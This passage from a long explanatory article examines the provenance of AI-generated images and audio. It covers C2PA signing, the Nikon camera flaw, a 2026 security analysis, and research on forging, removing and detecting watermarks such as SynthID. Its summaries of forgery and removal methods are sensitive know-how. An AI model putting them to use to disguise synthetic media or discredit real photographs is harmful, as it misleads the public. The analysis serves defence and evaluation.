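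1. It reads the manifest. If there are no syntax errors, the file is "well-formed".
2. It computes hashes of the statements and of the protected parts of the file, and compares them with the hashes in the manifest.
3. It uses the public key to verify the signature.
4. It checks the timestamp, and whether the certificate was current when the signer used it.
5. It may check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for example because somebody stole the key. If every check succeeds, the manifest is "valid".
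6. It traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list. If it finds one, the manifest is "trusted".

If harbour.png passes, the manifest and the protected parts of the file have not changed since signing, and the signer had access to a particular key. None of the six steps checks whether a camera captured the harbour.

C2PA acknowledges in its reply that Content Credentials do not establish whether provenance data is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a 2026 review, adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. An editing program that leaves out a picture's AI origin can therefore produce a manifest that passes verification. So can someone who discards an accurate manifest and signs a new one with different statements. Nemecek and colleagues list this replacement among the known attacks.

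The key may also reveal less about the signer than a reader expects. C2PA says that since version 2.0 of its specification, the signature has identified the software or device that made the manifest, and naming a person is optional.

Neal Krawetz, who runs the image forensics company Hacker Factor, has long criticised C2PA on these grounds. In 2024 slides for IPTC, he grouped it with ordinary metadata, arguing that both rely on the honesty of whoever inserts them. This understates what a signature adds, since a signature exposes later tampering and identifies a product to investigate. But the criticism is fair where the statement was already false when it was signed.

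### The camera that signed a pug

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures as it took them. Nikon presented the feature as protection against falsified images. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon's online service and loaded it onto the camera.

Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault. The photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture taken with another camera that had no certificate. Nikon suspended the service with a brief notice that did not describe the problem. Nikon Rumors reproduced the notice in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

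PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated one, not a photograph of a screen. Horshack did this without breaking the cryptography or extracting a key. The camera signed the file with its own key and nobody altered it afterward, so only the claim that the camera had captured the scene was false.

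Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to the service. Nikon therefore told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, which meant that honest photographers lost their credentials too. C2PA's design lets an authority revoke only the signatures made after a certain date and leave earlier ones valid, but that would not have helped here because the fault had been there since launch.

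Revocation works only if checking programs look for it, and PetaPixel reported that the available tools didn't by default. Horshack's forgeries passed the default check but failed when he turned on the revocation check. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to turn on that check by default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

### The 2026 security analysis

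In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several checking programs, and the conformance program through which C2PA certifies products.

Part of the work used formal methods, which check a protocol's design for flaws rather than one company's code. Researchers build a mathematical model of the messages the parties exchange, and software works out which sequences of events are possible if an attacker can intercept, copy and rearrange messages but cannot break the cryptography. The paper lists CPSA, a tool of this kind, among its keywords. According to UMBC's project page, *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, the team had already modelled TLS, the protocol that protects web connections,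 and no earlier critic of C2PA had used formal methods.

The model showed that the program that signs a picture and the program that checks it can end up with different timestamps for the same picture. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without detection. If the timestamp authority is honest, the replacement should always be later than the original, but a later date could still mislead people. Young and colleagues give the example of an old catastrophe presented as happening now.

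Golaszewski and colleagues judged C2PA against five goals. Only two of these are stated goals of C2PA, but the researchers argue that any such system also needs to meet the other three.

| Goal | Set by | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers detect changes to the manifest | C2PA | programs accept signatures from revoked certificates |
| Checkers detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | the same |
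| Signer and checker agree on the time | the researchers | an attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Checkers agree with one another | the researchers | one program reports a file as valid and another as invalid |
| Checkers detect changes to any part of the file | the researchers | a false location on a Pixel 10 Pro photograph goes unnoticed |

The pug is one of their examples. More than six months after the revocation, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid. Another program, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel had already reported it in September.)

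C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The permitted method asks the certificate authority about a particular certificate, which could reveal something about what a person is viewing. The researchers would prefer programs to download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, but the specification forbids this. C2PA instead recommends that signers record the certificate's status in the manifest, but that record can't reveal a fault discovered after signing.

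The false location is possible because the specification lets a signer exclude parts of a file from protection, for example so that a photographer can later remove the coordinates. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (October 2026), the security researcher David Buchanan used the same weakness to publish a picture showing the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August with a valid timestamp, correctly issued by the timestamp authority hours before the draw.

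The paper also found that some signed pictures become impossible to verify within months, partly because certificates expire. One picture from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The conclusion that C2PA fails all five goals sounds worse than some of the individual findings. That conclusion depends heavily on revocation, because someone with a compromised key that programs still accept can sign anything. The researchers do not dispute the cryptography, which they call "battle tested". Krawetz's involvement is another reason for some caution about the paper's framing. He had been evaluating C2PA since 2021, according to the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's talk notice *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). But the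 main examples are files that other people can test, and Buchanan's work supports the finding about unprotected data.

C2PA does not appear to have replied to the paper directly. In its 2025 reply to earlier critics, it distinguished the specification from products that implement it badly, and relied on the conformance program to find those products. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification depends largely on what companies report about themselves, with no examination of the product's functionality or source code. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, as Google did in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, published the same month as the paper, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

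### Which results Microsoft considers reliable

In their Microsoft report, Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for attempts to make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. To make an AI picture look real, a forger might sign it as a camera photograph with a certificate stolen from a device. A checking program can catch this if somebody has reported the theft and the program's list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise, it may present the picture as authentic. To make a real photograph look synthetic, an attacker can make a trivial edit with an AI tool or forge a watermark.

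Their report gives high confidence to the 16 combinations of results with a valid, matching manifest attached, and to four others in which the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A watermark or fingerprint alone is never enough for high confidence, which guards against forged watermarks. If somebody copies the watermark from harbour.png onto a real photograph, it will lead to the manifest for harbour.png, and the hash will not match the photograph. The report recommends that the program then avoid showing the public a result. But the hash will not match a resized copy of harbour.png either, so the method can confirm few of the pictures that websites have processed.

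High confidence in the match doesn't make the manifest's statements accurate, unless there is a secure online service of the kind Young and colleagues assume. They say a conventional offline camera cannot offer the same assurance without special protected hardware. On a personal computer, the owner can alter any program, including the one that writes manifests. Hardware can prevent the owner from extracting the signing key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using it.

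Forgery was considered more manageable on phones, which have stronger protections against tampering by their owners. But in August 2026, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* presented an AI-generated image that a public checking site accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app had the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance program. YouTube also described one of Buchanan's forged videos as "captured with a camera", until Google apparently removed the description manually.

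Apple announced its own system, Reference Image, the following month. The iPhone 18 Pro feature signs the pixel data at capture so that people can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Gregory (2026), who had argued for such features for more than a decade at WITNESS, welcomed it in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. Before the launch, Buchanan had predicted that Apple's control of both hardware and software would help, and that forgers might turn to photographing screens. The signature on such a photograph would be accurate, because the sensor did record the image on the screen, but it would not show that the scene in that image was real.

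### Copying an AI watermark onto a real photograph

A digital signature depends on the file it covers, so it fails verification if copied to another file. Many watermarks lack this protection because their detectors look for a signal in the pixels without checking whether it belongs with that picture. If somebody copies the signal onto a photograph, the detector will report the photograph as AI-generated.

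Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, forged several kinds of watermark using a single marked image and no knowledge of the watermarking software. They studied watermarks that software adds after a picture is finished. Other systems build the watermark into the generation process. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack on these systems that works on real photographs and that, according to the paper, people with no expertise in forgery could carry out.

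*PP-Mark* (2026) measured how often one such attack succeeds. The researchers tried to transfer watermarks from 100 watermarked images to 100 other pictures, one to each. They set the detectors to give a false alarm on 1% of unmarked pictures. The detectors accepted 92% to 97% of forgeries of the Tree-Ring watermark, depending on how long the attack ran, and all forgeries of another watermark, Gaussian Shading. These results are close to the worst case because the attacker used the same image generator as the target, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

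The paper proposes a replacement watermark, also called PP-Mark, whose detector accepted fewer than 1% of forgeries made with signals copied from Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading images. This result does not establish whether PP-Mark itself can be copied.

Other proposed defences try to make a copied watermark recognisable. *MetaSeal* (2025) ties a cryptographic watermark to the picture's content, so the watermark should not match a different picture. *Reject and Report* (2026) proposes Tripwire-WM, a system meant to reveal forgery. The paper's examples include a watermark forged onto a genuine photograph from a US military image library. It also warns that such forgeries could be used to discredit authentic photographs.

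None of these results shows that anyone has forged SynthID, and there is no evidence that anyone planted watermarks in the politicians' images that Full Fact investigated. But a forged watermark would leave a photographer in much the same position as those politicians, with only a denial to set against the detector's result. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy defence against claims that a real picture is fake, but most photographs do not have such a signature.

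Public detectors may make forgery easier. An attacker can submit many altered pictures to a detector and use the results to learn how it works, which Young and colleagues call an oracle attack. They recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. California's law and the EU's code of practice both call for public detectors, so companies have to balance the risk of forgery against their duty to let people check pictures.

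### Why a false origin is harder to notice

If a picture is renamed harbour.mp3, a music player that trusts the name will fail to play it, so the listener learns that something is wrong without having suspected the file or checked a list of trusted signers. A false type label can still do harm before anyone notices, as it did with the ILOVEYOU worm, but an expert who examines the bytes can see that the supposed text file is a program.

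A picture with a false claim of origin opens normally. Horshack's pug is a valid image file, and its pixels would decode the same way if a camera had captured them. Viewers can tell that the pug and the early lottery numbers are fake because their makers chose impossible scenes and explained what they had done. They would have no such clues with an ordinary picture of a harbour, signed the same way by someone who didn't disclose the forgery.

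## Watermarks in images compared with file signatures

A browser can display harbour.png even when the server labels it a JPEG, because the file's first eight bytes, its signature, identify it as a PNG. Of the marks of origin, a watermark is most like this signature because it is part of the content and is copied with the pixels. Unlike the PNG signature, though, a watermark isn't needed to display the picture.

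### Why type is recoverable and origin usually is not

The argument has four steps:

1. A decoder needs a file's structure. To display harbour.png, a program has to find the signature, the chunks and the compressed pixels where the PNG format says they should be.
2. Anyone who removes that structure breaks the file, so a file that still opens still shows its type.
3. No viewer needs a trace of the picture's origin. A program turns pixel values into coloured dots in the same way whether they came from a camera or a generator, so removing every trace of origin breaks nothing.
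4. A picture that opens normally may therefore contain no evidence of where it came from. Somebody has to write the origin in deliberately, or a later reader has to guess it from statistical traces.

The first two steps hold well for a PNG. If somebody overwrote the signature, a strict program would refuse the file, but a programmer could still recognise the chunks and restore the signature. The steps hold less well for files that fit two formats at once, such as the conference paper that HotCRP accepted as PostScript and Internet Explorer ran as a web page.

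Plain text is a harder test of the argument because it has no signature and almost no structure. Nearly any sequence of ordinary characters is a valid text file, so if the argument is right, a text file's exact type should be hard to recover. This is why Apache Tika identified so many .csv tables as plain text. For such files, as with origin, somebody has to declare the type or a program has to guess. The deciding factor is whether the reading program depends on the property, and programs usually depend on a file's type but can ignore its origin.

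Step 3 also leaves room for accidental traces. A classifier is a program that learns from many real and AI-generated pictures to tell them apart, without needing a watermark. Early generators made this easier by leaving characteristic flaws. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security, reports that newer generators no longer leave the flaws common in earlier ones. It cites a Microsoft study in which people identified AI-generated images correctly only 62% of the time. It adds that automated detectors do little better, mainly because ordinary processing after generation makes them less accurate.

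The remaining traces may not last. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, explain that developers train generators to produce output that is statistically indistinguishable from the human-made training examples. A classifier relies on places where the training fell short, so each improvement in the generator can remove some of its evidence. Developers of PNG software have no similar reason to make PNG files harder to recognize. A watermark detector avoids this conflict because the generator's developer adds the evidence deliberately.

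Even an accurate classifier might show only that some AI system made harbour.png. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, points out that the exact source usually remains unknown. Classifiers are therefore best as a fallback for pictures that never had a mark or have lost it.

Searching a database of fingerprints can also identify the origin of an unmarked picture, but only if a company deliberately recorded that origin beforehand. Gowal and colleagues note that storage costs and false matches increase as the database grows, so a company may have to delete older records.

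### How software embeds and reads a watermark

SynthID-Image uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. An encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one with the mark in it. A decoder takes any picture and returns a score for whether the mark is present. Developers train the two together, in outline like this:

1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. Software alters the marked picture at random, for example by cropping or compressing it. It does the same to an unmarked picture.
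3. The decoder classifies both pictures.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping the visible change to the picture below a set limit.

In symbols, training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

x is the picture, τ is the random alteration and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The correct answer is +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. d measures the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, and ε is the maximum difference allowed.

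Raising the limit on how much a watermark may change an image allows a stronger signal, which survives more damage but is easier to see. A longer message makes the compromise harder, because the same small change has to carry more bits. A PNG file's signature requires no such compromise, because it doesn't appear in the displayed image.

Other watermarks are added at the start of generation. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading put a pattern into the starting noise, and their detectors estimate that noise from the finished picture. These marks need not reduce a picture's quality, but they depend on the particular generator, and reading them can take much more computation. Google chose to mark finished pictures so that one system could cover all its current and future generators.

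A file signature either matches or it doesn't. A watermark decoder may recover only part of the message from a damaged picture, so its developers have to decide how many matching bits count as a detection.

### The detection arithmetic

Suppose the watermark in harbour.png is a known 256-bit message, and the detector reports it when at least 192 bits match. This is the same 75% threshold as in the joint check of manifests and watermarks. An unmarked picture should match about half the bits, or 128, by chance.

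Hoeffding's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce so many matches. If n independent bits each match with a probability of one half, the chance of getting at least t more matches than the average is no greater than e^(−2t²/n). Here n is 256 and t is 192 − 128 = 64, so the exponent is

−2 × 64² / 256 = −32

The false alarm rate is therefore below e^−32, or about 1 in 10^14. The exact probability for fair coin tosses is smaller, at about 1 in 4 × 10^15. The upper limit assumes that the detector looks for a single message. If it compared each picture with a million possible messages, one for each user, the limit would rise to about 1 in 10^8.

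A strict threshold makes a detector miss more marked pictures, because compression, cropping and other damage cause the decoder to misread some bits. The table shows roughly how many marked pictures a detector would find at the threshold of 192 and at a more lenient one of 154, if damage affected every bit independently and equally.

| Chance of reading each bit correctly | Average matches out of 256 | Detected at 192 | Detected at 154 |
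|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 230 | nearly all | nearly all |
| 80% | 205 | 98% | nearly all |
| 75% | 192 | about half | nearly all |
| 70% | 179 | 5% | nearly all |
| 65% | 166 | less than 0.1% | 95% |
| 60% | 154 | almost none | about half |
| 50% (no watermark) | 128 | below 1 in 10^14 | 0.07% |

If the decoder reads 70% of the bits correctly, the strict detector misses about 95% of marked pictures, while the lenient one finds nearly all. But the lenient detector would also wrongly flag about 700,000 of every billion unmarked pictures.

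Real damage can be this severe. Gowal and colleagues tested VideoSeal 1.0, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. Its decoder read 99.6% of the bits correctly in untouched pictures (about 255 of 256) and 60.5% after the harshest combinations of everyday changes (about 155). A detector with a threshold of 192 would miss nearly every picture damaged this badly.

Averages can hide such failures. Across 30 kinds of change at random strengths, the decoder correctly read 89.6% of VideoSeal's bits, or about 229. Yet the detector missed about 11% of the pictures, at a threshold lenient enough to give false alarms on about 0.1% of unmarked ones. If every picture had kept 229 bits, even the strict detector would have missed hardly any, so some pictures must have kept most of the message and others very little.

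### When the bits are not coin tosses

The figure of 1 in 10^14 holds only if the bits a decoder reads from an unmarked picture are random and independent. But decoders are neural networks reading real pictures, and their output can favour some bits over others. In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that the detector for SSL, an older watermark, often matched more than 70% of the bits on pictures with no watermark. If a 256-bit detector matched each bit of an unmarked picture with 70% probability, it would match at least 192 bits on about 5% of unmarked pictures.

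Gowal and colleagues also reject the coin-toss model, and measure false alarms on real pictures instead. They collect n unmarked pictures and count how many score at least as high as the picture under examination. If the count is k, the estimated probability of such a score without a watermark is

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

This works even if the bits are biased, as long as the collection resembles the pictures people will later check. But with 10,000 pictures, the lowest possible result is 1 in 10,001. Testing a claim of 1 in 10^14 this way would take about 10^14 pictures, far more than anyone could collect. The extremely low rates that developers quote are therefore usually calculated rather than measured, and they depend on assumptions about the bits.

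Small samples cause errors too. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) compares eight watermarks, with most of the thresholds set using 100 unmarked pictures and a target false alarm rate of 1%. With the same thresholds, five of the watermarks gave false alarms on 1.7% to 3.4% of 500 other pictures.

### What Google reports about SynthID-Image

By October 2025, Google had used SynthID-Image to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. The published tests cover SynthID-O, a version for outside partners that stores a 136-bit message in a 512-by-512-pixel image. Unlike VideoSeal, it has a separate detection score, so software can detect a mark without decoding the message.

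To test robustness, Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 everyday changes, including rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. They set each detector to wrongly flag about 0.1% of unwatermarked photographs.

| Watermark | Detected at random strengths | Detected at the harshest strengths | Detected after the harshest combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.1% |
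| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 27–28% |

The detector for StegaStamp, an academic watermark from 2020, found the watermark in every picture after changes to noise or image quality, but in only about a quarter after changes such as rotation and cropping. Human raters in the study noticed the most flaws in pictures marked with StegaStamp and the fewest in pictures marked with SynthID-O.

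These are strong results, although Google tested its own product and chose the changes. Even the harshest settings were changes that an ordinary user might make with a phone or a social media app, and they left the picture recognisable. The figures are therefore evidence about everyday use and do not measure resistance to people who try to remove the mark.

In the paper's threat model, attackers might want to remove a mark, forge one or steal the system itself. Their chances depend on whether they have the software, can submit pictures to the detector, or have the same picture with and without the mark. Google keeps its encoder and decoder private and can limit how often people query the detector. It also ties each mark to the picture's content to make the mark harder to copy. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible, so they try to make important attacks difficult and expensive.

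The system has two other limits that file signatures lack. Google can update its decoder, but it cannot change the marks in pictures already in circulation, so new software has to recognise old versions of the mark. An old version's weaknesses may last as long as the pictures do. Some pictures, such as a nearly uniform patch of colour, have too little detail to hide a signal in. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company can leave such pictures unmarked. A blank PNG still starts with the same eight bytes as any other PNG.

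In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI-generated content, while keeping the invisible SynthID watermark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). A viewer who sees a picture without the visible mark now has to use a detector to check for SynthID, or rely on a platform that does.

### When people try to remove the mark

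A watermark that survives a phone's photo filters may not survive somebody who wants it gone. In their study of proposed laws and policy documents, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Watermarking"*, list "honest" and "adversarial" robustness as separate properties. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, describe a case between the two, in which a user suspects that an ordinary edit will weaken the mark and chooses it partly for that reason. (Their results tables are hypothetical, so they give no evidence of how often this succeeds.)

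In the best-known theoretical result on removal, Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024 that generative AI can remove any watermark that changes a picture by less than a fixed amount, as Lee and Cho summarise it. The proof measures the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. This fits step 3 of the argument about origin. An invisible mark usually has to be a small change, so a generative model can redraw the picture without it and still produce a good likeness.

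The proof does not cover every watermark. A pattern in a generator's starting noise can affect the whole composition, so the marked picture may differ greatly from the one the generator would otherwise have made. Such watermarks are not necessarily durable. Tree-Ring works this way, and it was the weakest of the eight watermarks that Lee and Cho tested.

In a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference the same year, called "Erasing the Invisible", contestants had to remove watermarks while keeping the pictures looking good. In one track they knew which watermarking algorithm the organisers had used, and in the other they knew nothing about it. Each track had 300 pictures, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025). The organisers scored entries on the share of pictures in which a detector still found the mark, at a false alarm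 rate of 0.1%, and on a combination of image quality measures.

StegaStamp, which survived every change to noise and image quality in Google's tests, did not withstand skilled people trying to remove it, even though its makers had accepted visible flaws in exchange for a stronger signal. Even the fifth-placed of 65 entrants in a removal contest erased the watermark from all 150 of its test pictures. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), which describes the entry, gives a quality-loss score of 0.130 and calls the damage minimal.

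The competition is weaker evidence about SynthID. StegaStamp's software is public, so anyone can study it and practise attacking it, while Google keeps SynthID's private. The contestants also had skills that most people posting pictures online lack. But the result shows that a high score on everyday changes does not predict how well a watermark will withstand an attack.

### Edits that erase marks by accident

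Conventional editing software changes some pixels and keeps the rest, whereas an AI editor generates a new picture that resembles the original. If asked to change a harbour scene to sunset, it has to redraw the boats and water convincingly, but it doesn't have to reproduce an invisible watermark, so the watermark may be lost. A manifest can be lost in much the same way when a website resizes a picture.

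Lu and colleagues tested eleven existing watermarks and their own, VINE, on pictures that AI tools had edited or turned into video. They found that editing tends to remove fine patterns and leave broad ones. They argue that this happens because image generators learn to get the overall content right but are less accurate with small details. The table gives results for three of the watermarks, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Higher values in the second column mean the mark changed the original picture less.

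| Watermark | Closeness to the original (PSNR, in decibels) | Detected after edits to the whole picture | Detected after edits to part of it | Detected in video made from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 29.7 | 51–94% | 99% | 31% |
| TrustMark | 41.3 | 43–86% | 60–77% | 40% |
| VINE (robust version) | 37.3 | 87–97% | 93–100% | 36% |

The ranges cover different editing programs. VINE did better than StegaStamp in most of these tests and changed the picture much less, so designers can improve durability without making the mark stronger. None of the three did well when a generator turned a still picture into a video. The tests began at frame five, by which point the generator has redrawn everything and objects or the camera may have moved.

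VINE did much worse with a newer editor. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, edited pictures carrying VINE, TrustMark and SleeperMark watermarks with FLUX.1 Kontext, which follows written instructions. Detectors found only 16% to 75% of the marks afterward, even though the threshold was more lenient than in Lu and colleagues' tests. For VINE, the range was 24% to 65%.

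The losses were greatest when the edit replaced most of the scene, for example by turning a church into a Gothic cathedral. Losing a mark may matter less when the picture has become almost entirely different. But a quarter to two fifths of the marks also disappeared in a set of general photographs, where some edits only changed the lighting or added a butterfly. Each setting used only 30 test pictures, with two edits per picture, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

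Wu and colleagues tried to recover the lost marks by retraining the decoders on edited pictures. They used up to 3,200 examples, and the retrained decoders still found only 15% to 23% of the marks on new pictures of bedrooms, about the same as before. The paper gives a mathematical reason why retraining may fail. If an edited picture retains I bits of information about a random message of B bits, the chance that a decoder makes at least one error in the message is no less than

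1 − (I + 1) / B

If an edit leaves 9 bits of information about a 100-bit message, no decoder can recover the whole message more than 10% of the time. Detecting a watermark is easier than recovering a whole message, and the decoders had learned from only 50 original pictures, so the experiment does not prove that the information was gone. If the information was gone, no later software can recover it. When software fails to recognise an unusual file type, however, its developers can add the missing rule so that it reads the same file correctly.

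### Marks that survive editing

Lee and Cho reported much more encouraging results in October 2026. They tested eight watermarks on pictures from 100 descriptions, with five AI editors and five types of edit. Most of the watermarks were patterns in the generator's starting noise. After one edit, detectors still found seven of the eight in 98.6% to 100% of pictures on average, but found the eighth, Tree-Ring, in only 63% to 80%.

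The gap widened when the researchers added a change such as blurring or compression after the edit. Average detection of Tree-Ring fell to between 36% and 47%, while four of the other watermarks stayed above 99%. In a separate test of five edits in a row with one editor, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the others remained at 100%.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different watermarks and editors. Wu and colleagues mostly tested marks that software had added to finished photographs. Their results also varied greatly by editor. Detectors found SleeperMark on 99.9% of church pictures after edits with DiffusionCLIP, an older program, but on only 34% after edits with FLUX.1 Kontext. Surviving today's editors is therefore weak evidence that a watermark will survive future ones. A watermark also needs to resist forgery. Gaussian Shading survived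 almost everything in Lee and Cho's tests, but researchers forged it every time in the PP-Mark experiment.

Another approach is to change the editor. Wu and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Kontext to follow instructions while keeping any watermark already in the picture. With this version, called SafeMark, detectors found 97.8% to 100% of the marks. Its edits mostly looked very similar to the original editor's, although some fine textures were softer. Detectors found a watermark in at most 1.1% of edited pictures that had none to begin with, so SafeMark was not simply adding one to every picture. It also preserved messages it had not seen in training.

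Like configuring a website's resizing software to copy metadata, this depends on every company that makes an editor choosing to do it. The company also needs each watermark's decoder during training, which the owner of a private system may not want to share. Most editing companies could more easily add their own mark to the result, which would identify the picture as AI-edited even if the original generator's mark had disappeared.

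### Whether making removal harder is enough

People who build watermarks generally accept that a determined expert can remove them, but argue that a mark can still be useful. Gowal and colleagues aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale by people without access to Google's software. Susser and colleagues ask only for "some amount of friction" in removing a watermark.

That is a reasonable standard for many uses. Somebody who posts an AI-generated picture of a harbour for fun has little reason to remove the mark. A platform that labels most such pictures correctly is still useful if it misses a few, as long as users do not take a missing label as proof that a picture is real.

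Susser and colleagues think that watermarks are best for measuring how much AI-generated material a site contains, much as health officials test wastewater to follow a disease through a town. Suppose a detector finds marks on 8% of a site's pictures, and tests suggest that 80% of marks survive the site's processing. If false alarms are rare, about 10% of the pictures came from generators that add the mark. Losing the mark from any one picture hardly affects this estimate. But the estimate would be wrong if many people were removing marks and nobody knew how many, and it would leave out pictures from generators that add no mark.

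The standard is too low when a decision depends on a single picture, such as a photograph in a court case or one used to support a claim about an election candidate. Someone who made a false picture may be willing to spend days removing the watermark or hire an expert to do it, so the absence of a watermark would prove nothing.

Better watermarks also make deception harder only up to a point. Someone who wants an unmarked AI picture can use a generator that never adds a mark, which may be easier than removing one. Once it is easier, making the watermark on Google's pictures more durable doesn't make deception any harder.

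## Watermarks in AI-generated speech and music

People often hear a recording without receiving the original file, for example over the telephone or in the soundtrack of a video. Its metadata does not reach them, so a mark of origin has to be in the sound itself. Audio watermarks can survive MP3 compression and background noise, but several of the best-known ones disappear when a newer kind of compressor rebuilds the recording.

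### Tags that the listener never receives

An MP3 file can start with an ID3 tag, a block of metadata with fields for the title, artist and so on. (The tag's first three letters are "ID3", and browsers accept them as a file signature for MP3.) Suppose somebody clones a harbour master's voice and generates a message that the harbour is closed. The generator saves it as closed.mp3, with a tag that describes it as AI-generated. The tag can easily get lost:

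- If somebody plays the message down a telephone, the phone transmits only the sound.
- If a listener records it on another phone, that phone creates a new file with its own metadata.
- If an editor lays it under a video, the editing program decodes the MP3, mixes it with other sound and encodes the mixture in a new file.

An editing program could copy the tag to the video, just as a website can copy a picture's metadata when it resizes the picture. The telephone and the second phone never receive the tag, so they cannot copy it.

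A call in a cloned voice may not involve a file, because software can generate the speech during the conversation. Wen and Innuganti (2025), in *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, mention a telephone fraud that used a chief executive's faked voice.

Internet calls have type labels. Before the sound starts, the two phones agree on a format, using names such as PCMU, which come from the same registry as image/png. The receiving phone needs this label to turn the data into sound, but the call works without a label showing where the sound came from.

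### How AudioSeal finds the synthetic parts

AudioSeal, from Meta and the French research institute Inria, was the first speech watermark designed to show which moments of a clip are AI-generated. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes its two neural networks, which are trained together.

The generator takes a recording s, which is a list of 16,000 numbers for each second of sound. It produces a faint second sound, δ, of the same length. The marked recording is the sum of the two:

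s_w = s + δ

To keep the watermark inaudible, the researchers used auditory masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide a quieter one at the same moment and in the same frequency range. Their training software splits the speech and the watermark into short pieces by time and frequency, and compares the loudness of the two in each piece. It penalizes the generator most for the pieces where the watermark is loudest relative to the speech, so the generator learns to put the watermark where the voice masks it. In a listening test, marked clips scored 77 out of 100 for quality, against 80 for the originals.

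The detector gives each of the 16,000 numbers a score between 0 and 1. To train it, the researchers picked five windows, each a tenth of a second long, in every one-second clip. They usually replaced the marked sound there with the original speech, silence or another recording. The detector had to learn to give low scores where the marked sound had been replaced and high scores elsewhere.

Suppose a ten-second clip of the real harbour master includes 2.5 seconds of marked, AI-generated speech. A tag that describes the whole file as AI-generated would be misleading, but AudioSeal can locate the added words. By default, however, it averages its scores across the clip and reports a watermark only if the result exceeds 0.5. Even a perfect detector would average only 0.25 here and report no watermark, so a program that checks for inserted speech has to examine the individual scores.

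### What speech and music generators use now

ElevenLabs, whose main product is AI speech, began watermarking in June 2026. It started with speech generated by free users, using Google's SynthID, according to Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*. The company planned to add watermarks to paid plans, music and dubbing during July, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* Audio it generated before June has no watermark, and audio from other companies' models used through ElevenLabs generally doesn't have one either.

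Google's music generator Lyria 3 puts a SynthID watermark in every track, according to Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports the same for the newer Lyria 3.5.

OpenAI lists C2PA metadata and SynthID for its images, but only SynthID for its audio. That makes some sense, since metadata is less likely to reach a listener. But the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, normally requires both kinds of mark for audio too.

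Suno, which generates songs, committed to watermarking later. In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, its chief executive, Shulman (2026), announced on 6 August that it would adopt watermarking and fingerprinting "in the coming weeks". Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* pointed out that the details were vague. Shulman wants the marks to help music distributors combat fraud, but thinks artists and platforms should decide what to disclose.

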